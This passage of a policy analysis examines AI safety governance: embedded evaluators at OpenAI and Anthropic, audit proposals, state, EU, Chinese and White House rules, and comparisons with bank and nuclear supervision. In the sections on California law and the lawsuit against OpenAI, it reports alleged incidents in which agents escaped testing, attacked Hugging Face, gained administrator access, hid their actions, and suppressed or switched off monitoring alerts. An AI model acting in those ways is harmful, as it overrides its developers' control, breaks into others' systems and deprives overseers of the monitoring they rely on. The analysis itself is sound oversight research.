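The dismissed researchers and Zvi consider the pilot a retreat from Altman's pledge, though Zvi welcomes the individual projects. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That access would let evaluators find out what worries people without knowing whom to ask, which is a large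 part of what an ordinary employee can do.

METR also wanted a larger assignment than it got. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, and had asked to analyse internal incidents. The agreed work covers only one training run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which seems the most serious omission for a safety institution. An evaluator could establish that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether management ignored the results. Transluce may get closer to this question in early 2027, when a planned follow-up of about eight weeks would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

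OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

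OpenAI had examples to follow, although there is no agreed standard. Anthropic had described its arrangement with METR a month earlier. The day before that, METR had published its own proposed terms, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. OpenAI could have adopted those terms or explained why they wouldn't work. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as its talks went on.

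The advantage of a narrow scope is that a small team can finish the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's programme, saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Apollo's six people have four claims to investigate, and may well give a better answer to those four. But Apollo itself calls the pilot a first step and thinks a truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports.

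### What would a full audit involve?

Several months before the pledges, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits more demanding than either programme. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now works at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

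Brundage and colleagues want the audit to cover the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still cause harm if thieves can copy it, if staff use it internally without safeguards, or if the people who decide on launches never see the results. Auditors would examine model internals, training, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions, and would interview staff. Very sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system might analyse it and give the auditors only a summary, though they would then need a reason to trust the system.

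Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal sets out four *AI Assurance Levels*:

- Level 1 is the best of practice as it stood in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks.
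- Level 3 goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think anyone can yet reach the other two. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know, for example, that the company had disclosed every large training run. Methods for proving this still need research.

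METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to Level 2, since the team can find things out without waiting for the company to answer a questionnaire. OpenAI's four projects offer deep access to particular systems but don't yet assess the company as a whole.

The proposal also deals with audits that go out of date. Auditors would write down the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. A finding that assumed a model couldn't browse the internet, for instance, would lapse once the developer added a browser. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, and a launch or serious incident would trigger an additional review.

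The many contributors include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which would gain work if developers adopted the proposal. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them about what auditors need to see, but a weaker reason to accept their view that private auditors should do so much of the work. A government could employ the auditors directly, as governments do in banking and nuclear power.

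### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees at commercial nuclear power plants, usually at least two to a site. These *resident inspectors* can stay at one plant for up to seven years. Federal rules give them immediate access, equivalent to a regular plant employee's, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation requirements. The operator must provide their office, and the NRC publishes most of their inspection reports.

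Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but had worked from inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The inspectors had an employee's access but did not recognise the significance of what they saw.

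Anthropic prefers to compare its programme with bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangers early. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. In the United States the examiners work for the Federal Reserve or for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs but must keep most of what they find confidential. METR sees less of Anthropic than examiners see of a bank, but it has a much greater right to publish its findings.

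Bank examiners also come in larger numbers. About 65 OCC examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost the bank around $6bn. Those examiners had legal powers and still missed the problem, so six evaluators working at an AI developer by invitation will miss things too.

The usual worry about people who spend years inside a firm is *capture*, where they come to see matters as the firm does. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, reviewed the supervision of large banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found supervisors too deferential to the banks, and some of the staff he interviewed themselves called the problem capture. Interviews after a financial crisis may exaggerate it, because people are looking for an explanation.

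Statistical evidence on bank supervision is more encouraging. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere that don't. The banks with more attention held safer loans, and they grew as fast and were as profitable as the others. The study measured supervision in general, so it doesn't show how much having examiners work inside the banks contributed.

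Rotating evaluators is the standard remedy for capture, but it would be difficult in AI. Few people can do the work, and someone who leaves after five years takes away knowledge of systems that nobody outside the company has seen. Evaluators could still compare developers, which makes it easier to notice when one company's practices are unusual. METR has worked with at least four developers, but the information barrier around its team at Anthropic, which protects Anthropic's secrets, also prevents some of those comparisons.

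### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

METR's *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no payment for evaluating AI companies, although the companies have given it access and free use of their models. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. When METR published a funding update in August 2026, it had recently raised commitments of about $71m, so it could withstand losing a developer's goodwill.

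Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the industry. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Accenture and Anthropic have agreed to commit at least $1bn each to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but publishing a damning report about such a large partner would be awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn before Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in 2026, and its *About Apollo* shows that it offers a tool for monitoring AI agents. It excludes staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest, but this rule doesn't address the company's own hope of finding customers.

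Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections similar to those in financial auditing. Evaluators would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient evaluator. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some critics of private auditing think these measures wouldn't be enough and want the state to regulate developers itself.

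For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can let an arrangement lapse, which is easier than ending one. A nuclear operator can't dismiss the NRC's inspectors, but if Apollo's reports are embarrassing, OpenAI can decline to invite it back after the four months. OpenAI and Transluce have stated only an intention to work together again, and METR's second assessment still needs an agreement. Any evaluator that hopes for a second project has a reason to be accommodating during the first. METR is less exposed to this pressure than a commercial firm because its donors could keep paying its staff, but it would lose the access that lets those staff learn things nobody else outside the company can.

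## What do laws and agreements already require?

No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to keep their embedded evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, but most legislators have let developers decide who checks them.

A law can require a developer to have a safety policy, to have a body that carries the policy out, or to let someone else check the results. In the hypothetical release described earlier, developers trained a model for two more weeks after its filter had passed the tests. If the law required only a policy, launching without retesting the filter might breach that policy, but nobody would have to look for the breach. A compulsory board committee with its own auditors could learn of the problem before the launch. An annual outside audit might find it months later, because developers can make three major releases between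 audits.

The table sorts the main instruments by these duties.

| Instrument and force | Covers | Policy | Body | Check by someone else | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law), with a voluntary Code of Practice | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Yes | Code: assigned responsibilities, normally including a board committee | Code: outside evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
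| California, SB 53 (law) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500m in revenue | Yes | None named; policy must cover internal governance | None required; policy must cover use of third parties | January 2026 | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (law) | Similar to California | Yes | None named; policy must cover internal governance | No audit | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
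| Illinois, SB 315 (law) | Similar to California | Yes | None named; policy must cover internal governance | Annual independent audit | January 2027; policy and audits January 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| China, ethics review measures (regulation) | Organisations whose research, including AI research, is ethically sensitive | Yes, for ethics review | Ethics committee of at least seven | Outside experts review listed high-risk work | December 2023 | Administrative sanctions |
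| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Internal controls | Internal team and board committee | External auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 | None |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in about $1m every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of that year would have been about $1bn. The European penalty is the only one in the table that could pay for a large safety team.

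### The European code

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves companies mostly free to choose their internal organisation. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

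Signing the code is optional, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance to the Commission another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter comes closer than any American law to requiring a safety institution. Signatories must assign four responsibilities:

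- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk
- owning the risks and managing them day to day
- supporting and monitoring the people who own them
- giving the board, or another independent body, assurance that all this is adequate

This is the three lines model with board oversight added. Companies may adapt it to their size and structure, but the chapter also describes one arrangement that counts as good enough. A board committee or other independent body is responsible for oversight. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for monitoring and must not also run research or product development. An internal audit unit or its equivalent supports whoever provides assurance.

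OpenAI's safety teams have reported to its chief research officer since July 2026. If their leader is also the executive who monitors systemic risk, that arrangement is hard to reconcile with the chapter's model. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to somebody else, and it can argue that a different structure works just as well. A European regulator can ask whether OpenAI's arrangement fits the model, which is a much more precise question than whether the company takes safety seriously.

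The chapter also requires management to ensure that people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. It sets no minimum for any of these, so a regulator would have trouble proving that a team of 50 should have been a team of 100. A regulator could more easily act on a refusal, for example if company records showed that safety staff had repeatedly asked for computing time to finish a required test and hadn't received it.

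Signatories must normally get qualified independent evaluators to test a model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter quite a lot because there are so few evaluators in the world.

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, and it can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American developer uses only for its own research.

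### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies in full to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework covering ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

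That phrase is all the law includes on this point. It doesn't specify a committee, an officer, a budget or a reporting line. A developer could cover the ninth subject by describing a board committee that approves every release, or by writing that its head of research is responsible.

The phrase has some force because a company must comply with its own framework. If the framework says a committee reviews every release, launching without that review is a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Because the company writes the rules it must follow, its lawyers have a good reason to keep them vague. The company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could therefore dissolve a safety team named in the framework and wait up to 30 days to explain why. Outsiders would at least have an official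 date and a stated reason, which they never got for OpenAI's Preparedness team.

One useful part of SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its own models. The developer's framework must address the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell how detailed they are.

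The law is weaker on incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, but loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. The closest other category is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The agents did try to hide what they had done, but deception counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A safety team that wanted to use the law to get management's attention in July would first have had to make a difficult legal argument.

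New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely resembles SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. An office with its own staff could, over time, learn which companies actually do what their governance sections describe.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law but also requires audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The act also has rules on what the auditors may see, how long records must be kept and what the company publishes, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) reports that the bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0.

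Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. The change is real, because an auditor who can ask for minutes can find out whether the committee in a company's framework ever met. But the auditor mostly checks the company against its own policy, so a company that commits to little can easily get a clean audit report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. If so, Illinois's audits will matter well beyond Illinois, unless Congress cancels them before 2028.

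California has also considered bills about AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would in its original form have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would have given companies a financial reason to accept outside review, which the fines don't, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. Neither bill dealt with safety bodies inside developers.

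### China's ethics committees

China has the most explicit requirement for an internal review body. Its trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations working in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. The rule covers companies as well as universities. A committee needs at least seven members, including people with expertise in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, demand changes or reject it.

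So on paper, a Chinese ethics committee has a veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. After the committee approves a project, outside experts must review it again if it is on a list of high-risk work. The list includes algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake.

The measures come from research ethics, in which a committee reviews a proposal before the work begins. That suits a medical trial better than a frontier model, whose dangerous abilities may be unknown until training is well under way. The organisation also appoints its own committee, and "ethically sensitive" is vague enough that a developer might argue it doesn't cover ordinary model training.

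Chinese authorities have since tried to adapt the system to AI. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures on AI ethics, which provided for review committees and for outside service centres that could do reviews for organisations without a committee. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed an industry alliance's voluntary commitments, one of which was to set up organisational structures for safety. Much less is public about how Chinese developers put any of this into practice than about OpenAI's disputes.

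### The White House accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The one- or two-page document commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits". Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

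The first layer is internal controls. The companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models don't hack into systems. Monitoring during training is valuable because the summer's incidents happened before release. But the accord has no thresholds, so a company could detect an alarming capability, record it and carry on, and still meet its monitoring commitment. Automated AI research isn't on the list, although the list is only illustrative.

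The second layer requires each company to "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems, according to the wording quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. This team could be a version of internal audit, or three engineers who report to the head of research. The passage on the board committee refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the drafters had something like audit in mind. But they didn't require the team to be independent of the people who run the controls, or specify a minimum size, a budget or a right to see particular records.

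The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work. An auditor might examine how a company makes decisions, while an evaluator might spend six weeks testing a single model. A company can choose the narrower job and still meet its commitment. The accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also doesn't specify who pays or what the public may read.

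The last layer is an independent board committee that oversees the teams, receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The accord does not let it stop a launch. OpenAI already has such a committee. Most of its rivals' frameworks scored close to zero on this measure in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, so for them the committee could be the accord's biggest change. But they could also meet the requirement by adding a line to the duties of an existing audit committee that spends its time on accounts.

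The accord is weak, but its signatories have promised to have a team and a committee, which none of the American statutes requires. SB 53, for example, lets a developer describe whatever governance it has. The promise can also acquire some legal force, because a company that falsely tells customers it complies may face a claim for deceiving them.

### What the signatories have done since

There was little visible progress for two months. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials then met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

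The auditors arrive a month before the standards, which is a bit odd. They can use that month to get to know the company, but a company with only four weeks to choose an auditor will probably pick one it already knows. Illinois gave developers almost 18 months to prepare for the same step.

The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body. There is a good case for one, because without a shared standard, an auditor who finds that a company reruns its hacking tests after 80% of late changes to a model can't tell whether the company passes. The companies' engineers also know best what is practical.

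If three developers write the standard that their own auditors apply, they can set it at the level they already meet, and they have an interest in doing so. That would be harder if outsiders had votes, drafts were published, and any rejection of a stricter rule had to be explained in writing. It would also be harder if the government were prepared to write its own standard when the industry's was poor, but the administration has shown little interest in this. Its interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about February 2027, based on the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

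### Proposals in Washington

The accord leaves open the possibility of making its steps law, and several people had already offered Congress draft legislation. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models. The access period before release was 90 days in an earlier draft and about a month in the final order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

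The same week, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed compulsory federal rules. Large developers would publish frameworks, report incidents and hire an outsider every year to audit their compliance, including their "internal controls, and governance structures". The most capable models would also go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

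The blueprint would have auditors examine a company's governance, but it wouldn't require the company to have any particular governance body. It is better on internal use, because CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine powerful models that developers use only in-house and how the developers monitor them, whether or not the developers are launching a model.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) thinks the blueprint's greatest danger is the order in which its parts take effect. Congress can cancel state laws with a single vote, but building CAISI's testing methods and a supply of certified assessors would take years, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. If Congress cancelled state laws first, California would lose its working law before the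 replacement could function.

A rough calculation supports Khan's worry about the deadline. If each of the roughly five frontier developers has a major release every 110 days, CAISI receives a new model about every 22 days. If it had only one team, which needed a month per model, it would fall behind by the second launch, and developers could start releasing models it hadn't finished evaluating. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on CAISI's budget. Khan also suggests that with so few developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

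Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's, along with an essay by Amodei. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. That is much more power than OpenAI would give CAISI. It would also strengthen the position of a company's safety staff, because a manager who ignored their warning would risk the government finding the same fault and stopping the launch. But officials would hold the power to block, and a company could pass the test without a strong safety body of its own.

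In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Like OpenAI's blueprint, it would replace state rules with federal ones. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law, nor had a draft bill later attributed to Anthropic. The debate in Washington has mostly been about what federal officials may do to a model and which state laws survive, and much less about who inside the company should be able to say no.

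### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. Rather than wait for a better statute, he relied on two old, general kinds of law. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Public nuisance* law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

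California's 31-page complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face over two and a half days. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice of a flawed testing environment, the L.A. Times reports. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports these details and traces the figure of 80 incidents to OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed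 cyberattacks.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story. If candid reports become evidence in lawsuits, companies' lawyers will want to review them before safety teams publish them, which could make developers less open. But a company that could escape liability by disclosing incidents would have little to fear from them.

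OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other people's systems and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. That may not help OpenAI in court, where no judge has ruled on any of the allegations.

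The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices named in its complaint, and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court also counted a violation for each person who saw misleading statements.

The request for injunctions matters more for safety staff. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it does business, and such an order can be much more specific than a statute. A judge could in principle forbid certain tests until an outsider has inspected the sandbox, or appoint a monitor who reports to the court. But judges know little about sandboxes and may be reluctant to design a safety department. A settlement might achieve more, because the two sides could write the details themselves. Delaware negotiated its 2025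 commitment from OpenAI without a new law.

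## What have mandated internal safety bodies achieved in other industries?

A court order or settlement that specified how OpenAI must run its safety department would be new for an AI developer, but banks, airlines and food companies have faced similar requirements for years, with mixed results. Compulsory planning seems to have reduced toxic pollution. Compulsory risk committees had no measurable effect on American banks' risk, and Boeing engineers who checked aircraft for the regulator didn't prevent two crashes that killed 346 people.

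### When the firm knows more than the regulator

Most safety rules either tell a firm what equipment to use or set a result it must achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analysed a different approach, named in its title, in which the law makes a firm study its own risks and plan how to reduce them but lets the firm choose the safeguards. A law that requires a safety committee or a risk officer is a version of this approach that also says who must do the work.

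The approach suits a regulator who can't measure the harm cheaply and who oversees firms that differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to fit them all. Meat processing has both problems. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to identify the points where they could control contamination, set their own limit for each, keep records and correct any breach.

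Whether a firm looks hard for problems depends on what it expects to happen when it finds one. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a change that helps the public and also saves the firm $1m, so it will pay for the study if it costs less than $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a change that helps only the public, and the regulator would then make the firm carry it out for $2m, the firm can expect to lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the study.

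- Expected saving: 0.1 × $1m = $100,000
- Expected cost of the forced change: 0.1 × $2m = $200,000
- Value of the study to the firm: −$100,000, before paying for the study itself

The firm is now better off not looking for problems. Similarly, a developer that must delay a launch whenever it finds signs of deception has a reason to run fewer tests for it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that in most cases the regulator has to enforce both the search for problems and the repairs, which requires staff who can tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

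Food regulators often lacked such staff. The Food and Drug Administration, which covers fish, inspected each processor once a year and checked a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it. The Department of Agriculture always had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, and few had the expertise to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans.

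The rule is also hard to word. An inspector will struggle to prove a violation if it requires "appropriate" procedures, but listing every step takes away the flexibility the approach was meant to give firms.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI because the technology has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They compare this regulation to a dog's leash, which protects people only while somebody holds it. They cite evidence that foodborne illness fell after food-safety planning became compulsory, but warn that management-based regulation never guarantees good results.

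### Four mandates

The four laws below all require something inside the firm, though what they require ranges from one adviser to a company-wide procedure.

| Mandate | What the law requires | Protection from dismissal | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, large US banks | A board risk committee with an independent chair and a risk expert (above $10bn in assets at first, $50bn since 2018); a chief risk officer above $50bn | None in the act itself | Federal Reserve |
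| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A data protection officer at most public bodies, and at firms that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale | Employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job | National data protection authorities |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | A compliance function, independent of operations, at platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Board must approve the removal of the function's head in advance | Mainly the European Commission |
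| US aviation rules | A *safety management system*: procedures for finding hazards, reducing them, checking the results and training staff, under a named executive | None for safety managers as such; general protection for airline staff who report problems | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

None of the four gives the internal body a veto. A data protection officer advises and monitors, and nobody may tell the officer how to do either, but management can reject the advice. The chief risk officer of a large bank reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so a chief executive can't easily keep bad news from the directors. Article 41 comes closest to creating a safety institution. Its compliance officers must ensure that the platform identifies its large-scale risks and takes reasonable measures against them, and their head can warn the board directly.

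Protection from dismissal may not cover a reorganisation. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer when it outsourced the role. The GDPR only forbids dismissing an officer for performing the job, and Leistritz's reason was restructuring. German law also requires a serious reason for any dismissal of such an officer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may offer this extra protection, as long as companies can still remove an officer who is unfit for the role. An AI safety law copied from the GDPR alone might therefore have done little to protect a team like OpenAI's Preparedness group.

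American airlines have had to run safety management systems since 2018, under a rule from 2015. In 2024 the FAA extended the rule to aircraft manufacturers and charter operators and gave them three years to comply.

### What happened to the banks

The most useful research is on banks, because their share prices give a daily measure of risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the strength of the risk function at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, using measures such as the chief risk officer's seniority and the expertise of the directors who oversaw risk. Banks with high scores in 2006 owned fewer of the mortgage securities that were about to collapse and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The version published in 2013 covers 1995 to 2010 and also reports that high-scoring banks had fewer bad loans in the crisis.

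A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dubious mortgages, so the officer may not be the reason the bank took less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and by allowing for the effect of past risk on current controls. These methods help, but they can't fully separate the effect of a strong risk function from the effect of the cautious management that chose it.

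The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment because it forced some banks to create risk committees they hadn't chosen to have. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared 14 banks that had to add a committee with 38 that already had one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell by about the same amount in both groups after the law, so the new committees had no detectable effect. A comparison of banks just above and just below the law's $10bn threshold also found no detectable effect.

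Risk at the banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up higher, relative to banks that already had one, by 23% of the median bank's level. But only four banks had to appoint one, and the effect disappeared when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

Fourteen banks aren't many either, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison may also hide a benefit, because banks that already had committees had become riskier than the others during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. This is also a problem for the earlier study, because it means that having a committee didn't by itself keep a bank out of trouble.

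Both findings can be true. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong and senior the risk function was, whereas Dodd-Frank could only guarantee that one existed. A bank that wanted no interference could obey the law by appointing people it didn't intend to listen to. Other research that Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Risk committees that financial firms set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Another study found that banks used more risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, possibly because managers felt freer to take risks once someone else was in charge of managing them.

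*Risk governance* found more favourable evidence among American banks that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. Banks whose boards decided in advance how much risk to accept (their "risk appetite") performed better. This is an association, and better-run banks may have been more likely to adopt the practice.

### Pollution, privacy and planes

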